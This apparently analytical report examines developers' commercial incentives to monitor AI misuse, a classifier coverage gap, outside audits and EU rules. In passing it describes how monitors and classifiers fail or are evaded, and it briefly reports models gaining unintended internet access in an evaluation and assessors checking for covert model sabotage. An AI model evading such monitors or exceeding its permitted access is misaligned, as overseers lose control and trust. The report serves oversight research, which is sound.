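Anthropic's retention rule risked sales, but most of the people the rule protected were not Anthropic's customers. If someone uses Claude to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Economists call this an externality, because the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. A developer that considers only its own profit will therefore spend less on preventing misuse than the harm justifies.

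Some misuse hurts the developer, though, and a developer may monitor strictly for that reason alone. Its decision depends partly on what its rivals do.

### Two developers and the same customers

Suppose two developers sell equally good models, and each would make a profit of $100 million a year if there were no misuse and no monitoring. The other figures are also invented:

- Strict monitoring costs a developer $20 million a year.
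- A lax developer loses $30 million a year to payment fraud, copying of its model and bad publicity.
- If only one developer is strict, customers worth $40 million in profit move to the other.
- Misuse of each lax developer's model does $300 million of harm to outsiders.

The table shows the yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 80, B 80 | A 40, B 110 |
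| A is lax | A 110, B 40 | A 70, B 70 |

A and B each make $30 million more by being lax, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up lax and make $70 million each, although they would make $80 million each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders suffer $600 million of harm, which doesn't affect either developer's choice.

In general, strict monitoring pays if

D + s × H > C + L

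Strict monitoring pays when D + sH is greater than C + L. D is the developer's own losses that monitoring prevents, H is the harm to outsiders, and s is the share of that harm the developer has to pay for. C is the cost of monitoring, and L is the profit lost when customers prefer a laxer rival. In the example, D + sH is 30 + 0 and C + L is 20 + 40, so strict monitoring does not pay.

A developer with no rival would lose no customers by monitoring strictly, and would do so because its $30 million benefit would exceed the $20 million cost. If monitoring cost $50 million, the developer would be lax, although strict monitoring would prevent $330 million of harm. Competition makes the problem worse, but the externality alone can cause it, because the developer bears only a small part of the harm.

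If a rule makes both developers monitor strictly, customers can't leave one for laxer monitoring at the other, and each developer makes $80 million instead of $70 million. Both should prefer the rule to staying lax, unless each would lose more than $10 million of profit from customers moving to models the rule doesn't cover.

Liability can make strict monitoring profitable even if developers are not all subject to the same rule. If a lax developer had to pay for more than 10% of the harm its model did to outsiders (10% being $30 million), monitoring strictly would be more profitable whatever its rival did.

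In this example, strict monitoring would lose the developer money even if the monitoring were free, because it would avoid $30 million of losses but lose $40 million in business from customers. Monitoring that customers mind less would help more than cheaper monitoring. If letting customers hold the records cut the lost business to $5 million, strict monitoring would be profitable even at its original cost of $20 million, because the total cost of $25 million would be less than the $30 million of losses avoided. This is a good commercial reason to build systems like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing.

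Developers also compete year after year, which could keep them strict even without a rule. One that turned lax would gain $30 million in the first year. If its rival then did the same, it would make $10 million a year less than before, which would cancel the gain after three more years. But this deterrent works only if each developer can tell when the other has turned lax. Retention terms are public, but developers don't publish the score at which a classifier blocks a request, so one could quietly relax its screening to reduce refusals.

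### When customers want more safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety if customers suffer when an AI model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing integrators, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. Each agency pays for its own accidents, so a safer chatbot gives it an advantage over the others. In the paper's model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

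The developer may still spend too little, because it gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. If agencies pay by subscription, the developer's share of the gain equals its bargaining power. A developer with 40% of the bargaining power would get $4 million from an improvement worth $10 million to the agencies, so it wouldn't spend $5 million on it. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the missing $1 million, but they don't do so when each negotiates separately.

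Tsoy studies safety training and excludes catastrophic harm, so the model is a poor guide to a developer's incentive to monitor for bioweapons misuse. It is more relevant to monitoring that protects integrators, for example from stolen API keys. One monitor can serve thousands of integrators, so a large developer has more reason to build one than a small developer does.

Rules that bind only the developer or only the integrators can backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety standard for integrators alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer can leave the safety work to them. A light duty on integrators to watch their users might similarly lead a developer to cut its own pattern monitoring, which no integrator could replace. Suitable standards for both sides can leave both better off,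 as in the two-developer example. Tsoy didn't find the backfiring effect and attributes the difference to simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining, so the effect is a risk to consider when designing a rule, though it does not hold in general.

### What makes laxness attractive

Steven Swift of Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag that frontier developers gain little from offering true zero retention. The gain comes from customers who reject a rival's terms, and is the $40 million in the example. OpenAI could hope to win such customers when it kept zero data retention in August.

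Losing a customer over strict monitoring costs a developer more when customers' spending is growing fast, and Anthropic's existing customers were together spending about nine times as much as a year before. Investors will also see slower growth in the developer's financial accounts, but not the attacks that monitoring prevented.

Customers who dislike every developer's terms can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer sees their prompts. The table combines estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones. The estimates come from CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress). GLM is the model family of the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

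| Estimate | Open-weight model | Overall lag | Lag on cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Not measured | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | 4 months on average | Not measured |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Not measured | 6 to 7 months |

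AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The order can even reverse on a single test, as when GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

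Many businesses don't need the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Open-weight models are also often cheaper. Based on advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time.

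Open-weight models also reduce the harm that strict monitoring can prevent. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An attacker who can do this has less reason to risk being caught using Claude. But open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, which still matters to customers and attackers who want the strongest model. A developer therefore takes the least commercial risk by monitoring strictly on its newest models, as long as no closed rival offers an equally good model on easier terms.

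Discovering misuse can also oblige a developer to act. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but doesn't require them to search for it. De Mello Barreto warned in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025) that a duty only to report may lead AI companies not to look. Even without such a duty, a developer that never looked could say it didn't know about an attack, while a stored alert could help a victim argue that the developer knew and did nothing.

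Under Private Safety Processing, a severe cyber alert might be enough for a victim to claim that OpenAI had a warning, but too little for OpenAI to judge whether the warning was right. Fear of creating obligations by detecting misuse hasn't stopped Anthropic from looking for it and publishing many of the cases it finds.

### What makes strictness attractive

Distillation threatens the developer's own business. US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The estimate is necessarily rough because nobody can observe what customers would have bought if the copies didn't exist.

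Distillers pay for the tokens they use, but the developer loses little revenue by banning them. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have brought Anthropic about $8.5 million if each had cost 5.6 cents, the price of the short biology exchange in the earlier example. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because, it says, people most often exploited these routes to set up false accounts.

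Payment fraud also costs the developer money. If someone spends $1,000 on a stolen credit card and the bank reverses the payment, the developer has already paid for the computing. Anthropic spent about 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could lose around $550 in this case. When a thief uses a stolen API key, the key's owner may be billed for the use as well as suffering a break-in. Honest customers therefore have good reason to want both kinds of monitoring.

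A developer's reputation suffers most when outsiders can connect an incident with its model. The connection was clear when OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, which was good publicity for an open-weight rival.

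The victim of an ordinary computer break-in may never learn which model the attacker used. Much of what the public knows about attacks with Claude comes from Anthropic's reports, so a developer that looked less carefully for misuse could appear to have a better record. Monitoring benefits a developer's reputation more reliably when victims, journalists or other companies can discover misuse on their own.

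Governments can ask developers to be strict even where no law requires it. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for cyber risk. This gives their developers a reason to show good safeguards. But the framework reportedly didn't cover open-weight models, so it could also push customers towards them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary in February 2026.

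Insurers could charge developers less for monitoring carefully, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, if they had evidence that monitoring reduced claims. Large customers can refuse to buy from developers that don't monitor well. But a customer such as a bank mainly needs monitoring that protects the bank itself, which may do little for people attacked by the developer's other customers.

### Which kinds of monitoring pay, and why audits may not

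A developer has the strongest commercial reasons to monitor when misuse harms the developer itself and monitoring does little harm to honest customers. The ratings below are judgments based on the costs and benefits already described.

| Misuse | Who suffers most | Burden on honest customers | Commercial reason to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The developer | Some identity checks | Strong |
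| Payment fraud and stolen keys | The developer and the account holder | Small | Strong |
| Help with biological weapons | The public, though a publicised case could also ruin the developer | Refusals for some researchers | Moderate |
| Cyberattacks on outsiders | The victims | Refusals for security staff, and stored text | Weak to moderate |
| Fraud by a paying customer | The victims | Small, but the developer loses the account | Weak |

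The same reasoning favours methods that don't need stored text, such as screening and the analysis of account records. Identity checks make commercial sense for a few dangerous capabilities, but requiring them for every new account would drive away many ordinary customers.

A developer may act even when its commercial reason to do so is weak. Anthropic banned the dating-app studio, although the studio's victims were strangers to the company. Most of the studio's accounts were linked to proxy networks, as distillers' accounts often are, so checks that protect a developer from distillation can also protect other people.

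A developer can want its monitoring to work well without wanting an outsider to measure it. Catching a distiller protects the developer's business even if no outsider checks the monitoring. An audit brings in extra money only if customers, insurers or governments reward a good result, and it may reveal an embarrassing one.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not use its biological classifiers to block any traffic from the outside workers who give feedback on its models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but its reputation could have been seriously damaged if an auditor had found the gap first.

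Developers also keep details of their monitoring secret for security reasons, which are hard to separate from a wish to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of the public version of its risk report. Publishing them would have helped people evade the monitors, but withholding them also makes the company harder to criticise.

Anthropic accepts some scrutiny. It disclosed the classifier gap itself and let a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. A developer that monitors strictly also has a commercial reason to accept an audit, because without audits a lax rival can make the same claims about its monitoring.

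### What developers have done in practice

In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by companies from regions Anthropic doesn't serve, including China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives both security and commercial reasons: Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and the companies could use distillation to compete with American ones.

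Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies covers firms that will never train a rival model, such as a shoe manufacturer. A purely commercial ban would probably have targeted only AI companies, so this breadth suggests that security mattered, or that Anthropic wanted a rule that was simple to apply. The ban also cost Anthropic money, and Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive discussed its effect on revenue.

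Such bans don't necessarily protect a developer from competition. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that the lack of OpenAI's products in China had already encouraged the growth of Chinese models. The ownership rule also didn't stop Alibaba's campaign the following year.

OpenAI's decision to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor is harder to interpret. SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock (Shah and Kalia, Reuters). The purchase gave SpaceX a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

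In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It adds that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also mentions its new accountability for how customers use Astra, a model it had not yet released. A developer that relies on an integrator to control the integrator's users has good reason to care whether the integrator keeps its promises.

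IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision also strengthens OpenAI's own product, Codex, and makes access to models a competitive tool. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI can then see who holds each account, which helps monitoring, but it also deals directly with a rival's customers. OpenAI chose the longest notice period in the contract, which suggests it saw no urgent danger in Cursor's existing use. It refused to supply future models, for which both the possible misuse and the competitive advantage would be greater.

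Limiting the release of a powerful cyber model looks less like an attempt to make money. Anthropic gives up sales by selling Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, and it launched the model at the same price as Fable 5. If it had wanted to profit from scarcity, it would probably have charged more. But a limited release can still benefit the company by creating publicity, protecting its reputation and saving scarce computing capacity.

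Zhipu did something similar with GLM-5.3. Axios reported in August that it was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on cyber tasks. Such early access can give defenders a head start, but once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor how they are used.

Rival developers have also cooperated against distillation, as the two-developer example predicts, because copying hurts all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Warning the others about a network of false accounts costs a developer little and doesn't impose stricter terms on honest customers. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek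 moment* presents the cooperation as a defence of the US companies' commercial edge against Chinese competitors that are reducing the US companies' pricing power.

Anthropic emphasises that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Those limits could both reduce a security threat and hold back Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack also combines security and commercial concerns, because it counts improvements in coding, offensive cyber skills and biology.

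We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's treatment of distillers which motive matters more. Cases where the motives conflict are better evidence. If a developer gives up a large, profitable account to protect strangers, and nobody outside would have discovered the misuse, profit is a poor explanation. Outsiders seldom learn of such a case unless the developer publishes it, and publishing it improves the developer's reputation.

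## Can outsiders check that monitoring works?

A developer's promise to monitor its customers doesn't show outsiders how well the monitoring works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) claims that the company has monitoring in "most" internal and external deployment settings. No large developer appears to publish enough for customers, regulators or other outsiders to work out which settings are unmonitored or how much misuse the monitoring catches in the rest.

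### What an auditor would ask for

Six kinds of evidence would let an auditor test such a promise.

| Evidence | What an auditor could learn from it | What outsiders get in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone has altered the record of alerts, reviews and staff access | Anthropic says it logs staff access to stored conversations this way, but has announced no outside reader |
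| Coverage counts by product and customer type | Where the monitors actually run | General statements |
| Planted test cases | The detection rate for known kinds of misuse | Government and hired testers attack screening; little or nothing on pattern monitoring of customers |
| Samples of flagged and unflagged traffic | How many flags are mistaken, and what the monitor misses | No routine access |
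| Time from first misuse to suspension | How much an attacker can do before the developer stops him | Dates in some published cases |
| Records of exemptions | Who escapes which monitoring, and who approved it | Written policies, without the number of customers or their share of traffic |

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. In one common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. A developer that sends the latest hash to an auditor every evening can't later rewrite the whole chain without being detected. But an auditor can't tell from the log whether the software failed to write an entry in the first place.

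In a planted test, the auditor sends harmful requests through ordinary accounts and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the true detection rate for requests of that kind probably lies between 83% and 94%. Pattern monitoring is harder to test because each test is a campaign of many requests from several accounts over days or weeks, so an auditor can run fewer of them. If the monitor catches 16 out of 20 campaigns, the true rate probably lies between about 58% and 92%.

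The monitoring team shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it may watch them more closely. This is harder to arrange if the developer checks identities, because the auditor then needs accounts under other names. A senior executive could approve the test accounts without telling the monitoring team.

An auditor can estimate the screen's precision fairly easily by reading a sample of flagged traffic. Finding harmful exchanges in the unflagged traffic is much harder. In the earlier example of 1 billion exchanges a day, the screen missed 100 harmful ones, or one in 10 million, so an auditor would have to read about 30 million randomly chosen exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Reading the exchanges that scored just below the classifier's threshold makes more sense, but it won't find attacks that the classifier scored as completely harmless.

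Anthropic has let outside researchers study how people use Claude. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Auditors could use a similar partnership to check monitoring, though the pilot itself wasn't an audit of monitoring.

Auditors can also use planted campaigns to measure reliably how long suspension takes, because they know when each campaign began. Published cases are misleading because they leave out attackers the developer never noticed. If a developer catches five of ten attackers after ten days each and never notices the rest, its published cases will show an average of ten days, even though half the attackers are still active.

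### How 133 million exchanges escaped the classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a coverage failure in which its biological classifiers did not run at all for eleven months on the platforms its outside contractors used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes the failure to a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The setting turned off logging as well as blocking, so reviewers received no alerts.

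Contractors aren't API customers, but a similar setting could exempt a product or a large account. The gap also mattered in itself, because outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic discovered the gap some time after publishing its first risk report in February 2026, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026). Neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains how. In April, an outside tip exposed a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which had no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it. However, the route had been open for several weeks,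 so an auditor measuring from the first misuse might have recorded a response time of weeks.

Anthropic could investigate the larger gap because it still had the transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the human users had sent, and this flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen conversations from those exercises. They found a handful that might have been dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

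This is good evidence about the conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged. The two press accounts mention no sample of unflagged conversations and no test of how many planted examples Sonnet 5 would have caught. Without at least one of these, an outsider can't estimate how much the search missed. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published, and believes the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

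An auditor could have found the gap by counting flags. The platforms handled about 12 million exchanges a month, and the classifiers recorded no flags. Sonnet 5's later search averaged about 109 flags a month. The two systems would not have flagged exactly the same conversations, but month after month with no flags should have made anyone suspicious.

Planting a test request on each platform would have been even quicker. The auditor would have had to look for an entry in the classifier's records as well as read the answer, because Claude's training might have made it refuse even with the classifiers off.

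Both checks require the auditor to know that the platforms exist. Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its February report, so an auditor who worked from the company's own list of risky products would probably have missed them too. It would be better to start with the servers. If the machines that run Claude produce 100 billion tokens in a day and the monitored products account for 97 billion, the auditor should look for the other 3 billion. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the flag stopped the software from writing the entries at all.

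### Outside review of the risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain a lot that outsiders would not otherwise know, including the contractor gap. The *Risk Report* (2026) also has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with a section on evaluating that monitoring. But Anthropic writes the reports, and outside review of them has been narrow. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development, which is separate from biological weapons.

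Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, may request outside review of a whole report. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and recommends that it do so next time.

In his post, he also recalls an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. The data already existed, but nobody had a reason to look at it before then, and a regular audit would provide such a reason.

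METR has also examined several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. Each company then approved what METR could disclose about it. Such an agreement gives an auditor access, but readers have to trust the auditor's judgment of evidence they can't see.

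### What the government institutes tested

The US and UK government institutes, CAISI and AISI, have tested Anthropic's screening. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually good access. The testers received several early versions of the constitutional classifiers, models with and without safeguards, and internal documents that described known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether each change to a request was helping it get past the classifiers, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether the request succeeded.

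The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after Anthropic deployed the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of them, and one led it to restructure the whole system. This is persuasive evidence that outside testing improves screening. But Anthropic chose what to report, and the account gives no detection rate.

Anthropic published the account in September 2025, about four months after the contractor gap opened. The institutes were testing how well the classifiers worked where they were running. Their testing could have made the classifiers nearly impossible to bypass and still not revealed that 50,000 people were using Claude with no classifiers running.

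CAISI has also worked with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack would have let an outsider take control of the user's session. Customers have good reason to want such tests, but the tests measure a product's security and don't show how often OpenAI notices a customer misusing it.

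Much of the other outside testing measures what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's cyberattack skills, deception and ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. The results help a developer decide how much monitoring a model needs, but the monitoring must be tested separately.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

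| Assessor | What it examines first | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's approval for substantive talks with staff not already on an approved list |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
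| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use. None of them examines how OpenAI monitors API customers. METR may later assess OpenAI's monitors more broadly, but the two organisations had not agreed on the scope when OpenAI announced the programme.

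OpenAI intends to let outsiders examine safeguards on released products eventually. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists these safeguards among the areas that OpenAI set out for assessment in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could use, as long as it has a limit.

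Critics argue that the access falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Someone auditing monitoring would need those messages because, if an engineer switches off a classifier to fix a fault and forgets to switch it back on, a message to a colleague may be the only written trace.

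Time also limits what outsiders can check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor reviewing a month of API traffic would have far more to read.

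The agreements include some protections for the assessors. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce will report every request for access that OpenAI declines and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo has similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Readers should therefore be able to see what access OpenAI refused.

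OpenAI told NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the work but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A bank that chose OpenAI for its monitoring policy would care more about that check than about any of the four projects.

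An earlier pilot suggests that outside checks are worth having. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, but that they had not verified the fixes and published only a summary.

### Scoring what companies write down

Outsiders can also score developers on their published safety frameworks and their answers to questionnaires, which requires no access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model. OpenAI replied that it had worked with the US and UK institutes and with independent labs including METR and Apollo Research, and that outside assessors had received early and final versions of its o3 model.

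Scores based on such material are useful for comparing what companies have promised, and they put some pressure on a company that has promised nothing. But they can't reveal a classifier that is switched off, because the person filling in the questionnaire may not know it is off. In February 2026, while the contractor gap was still open, Anthropic rated its biological risk as very low, apparently in good faith, so a scorer would have had no reason to mark the company down.

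### 200 referrals out of how many?

Developers sometimes publish counts of the actions they have taken. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 over possible violence it spotted on ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give a figure for an earlier quarter or the number of users, conversations or arrests. A count of suspended API accounts would have the same problem.

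Suppose OpenAI made 200 referrals in a quarter, and 180 of them concerned real threats. The published number would be 200 whether users discussed 225 real threats on ChatGPT that quarter, of which OpenAI caught 80%, or 18,000, of which it caught 1%.

A rising count is just as ambiguous. If OpenAI makes 300 referrals the next quarter, its detection may have improved, but it may also have gained users or begun to refer weaker cases. Counts of banned accounts are even less informative, because the attacker decides how many accounts to open. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, but the campaign that used them soon resumed from other accounts.

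Publishing the number of users would show how often OpenAI refers people to the police, but not its detection rate, which also depends on how many real threats it missed. Outsiders can estimate the detection rate from cases that someone else discovers independently. Suppose the police learn of 50 planned attacks from relatives and neighbours, and find that each suspect had discussed the plan with ChatGPT. If OpenAI had already referred 10 of the 50, its detection rate is about 20%. The estimate will be too high if the plans that relatives notice are also the easiest to spot in a conversation.

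Security companies could do the same for API misuse. Whenever they find that an intruder used a particular model, they could ask the developer whether it had flagged the account before the victim complained. A few dozen cases would be better evidence of how well detection works than any number of bans.

A count of referrals alone also doesn't show how many were mistaken. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a news report about a man in Brazil whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Rijo notes that OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will contain. The most useful figures would be the number of conversations flagged, reviewed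 and referred, and the number of referrals that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's threat reports contain much more detail about far fewer incidents. They are good evidence of what attackers attempt, but Anthropic presents the incidents as a selection, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often such attempts happen.

### Auditing conversations that nobody keeps

Anthropic could search the contractors' conversations months later because it had stored them. If the same flag had switched off the classifiers for a ZDR customer, Anthropic might have been able to count the unscreened exchanges, but nobody could have found out what was in them.

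Customers still have their own records, but an auditor needs their permission to read them. Criminals will refuse, and so will law firms that have done nothing wrong but want to keep their clients' affairs private. The customers who agree will therefore not be representative of the rest. An audit would also let another outsider read private text, which these customers took steps to prevent.

An auditor can do some checks without seeing customers' text. A developer could provide daily counts of exchanges served, screened and flagged for each product and type of contract. These counts would reveal very little about any one customer if each group included many customers, and they would have been enough to expose the contractor gap.

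Planted tests also avoid the conflict, because the auditor wrote the text and can keep a copy. An auditor with a ZDR account could send harmful requests and compare its copy with the developer's flags. It could then run a campaign of harmless-looking requests twice, once under ZDR and once under ordinary 30-day retention. The difference in detection would show how much ZDR weakens monitoring, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published.

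An auditor can test monitoring run by customers only if a customer volunteers. A bank, for example, could let the auditor play a thief who has stolen one of its API keys. The test would measure whether the software raised an alert and how long the bank's security team took to read it and cancel the key. Large banks already pay testers to attack their systems, so this should not be hard to arrange.

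Attested software, in which hardware proves to a remote party which program is running, would help with the customers who don't volunteer. An auditor could approve one version of the monitoring program, and each customer's system could then confirm that it was running that version. The auditor would still need planted tests to measure how much the program catches. The program should also report how many exchanges it has read, because it can't catch anything in traffic that never reaches it.

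An auditor could also have software read material that people are not allowed to see. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it check the August report's misalignment section for omissions. After 24 minutes, the model produced a broadly favourable review with three criticisms, all of which Anthropic published. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that should have appeared in some form in the public version.

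The reviewer had access to Slack, which OpenAI's human assessors lack, but Anthropic had built the reviewer and set its task. An outside auditor could run a model of its own choice on sealed hardware and take away only the conclusions. The auditor would have to test that model too, by deliberately introducing a few omissions and checking whether the model found them.

An outside reviewer can't read ordinary zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic, because the provider doesn't keep it. An auditor can still test the screening by planting simulated attacks. If it misses 10% of them, the auditor can estimate that it also misses about 10% of real attacks, provided that real attackers behave like the simulated ones. But the auditor can't identify the customers who carried out the missed attacks or warn the people who were harmed.

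## What does the law require, and what could it add?

The EU, California and New York regulate developers of the most capable models. They mainly require developers to assess risks, write down their safeguards and report serious incidents. None of them specifies how a developer must monitor its API customers, how long it must keep their text, or how much misuse it must catch. Privacy law and professional secrecy give developers and customers reasons to keep less text.

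### European rules: monitoring as one option on a list

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce systemic risks (including risks from how people use them), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The article doesn't mention monitoring, but a developer could hardly reduce risks from use without some.

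The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes into more detail. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories need safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The code's examples include filtering inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. It also lists eleven ways to monitor a model after release, including privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. Signatories must consider the list but can choose other methods.

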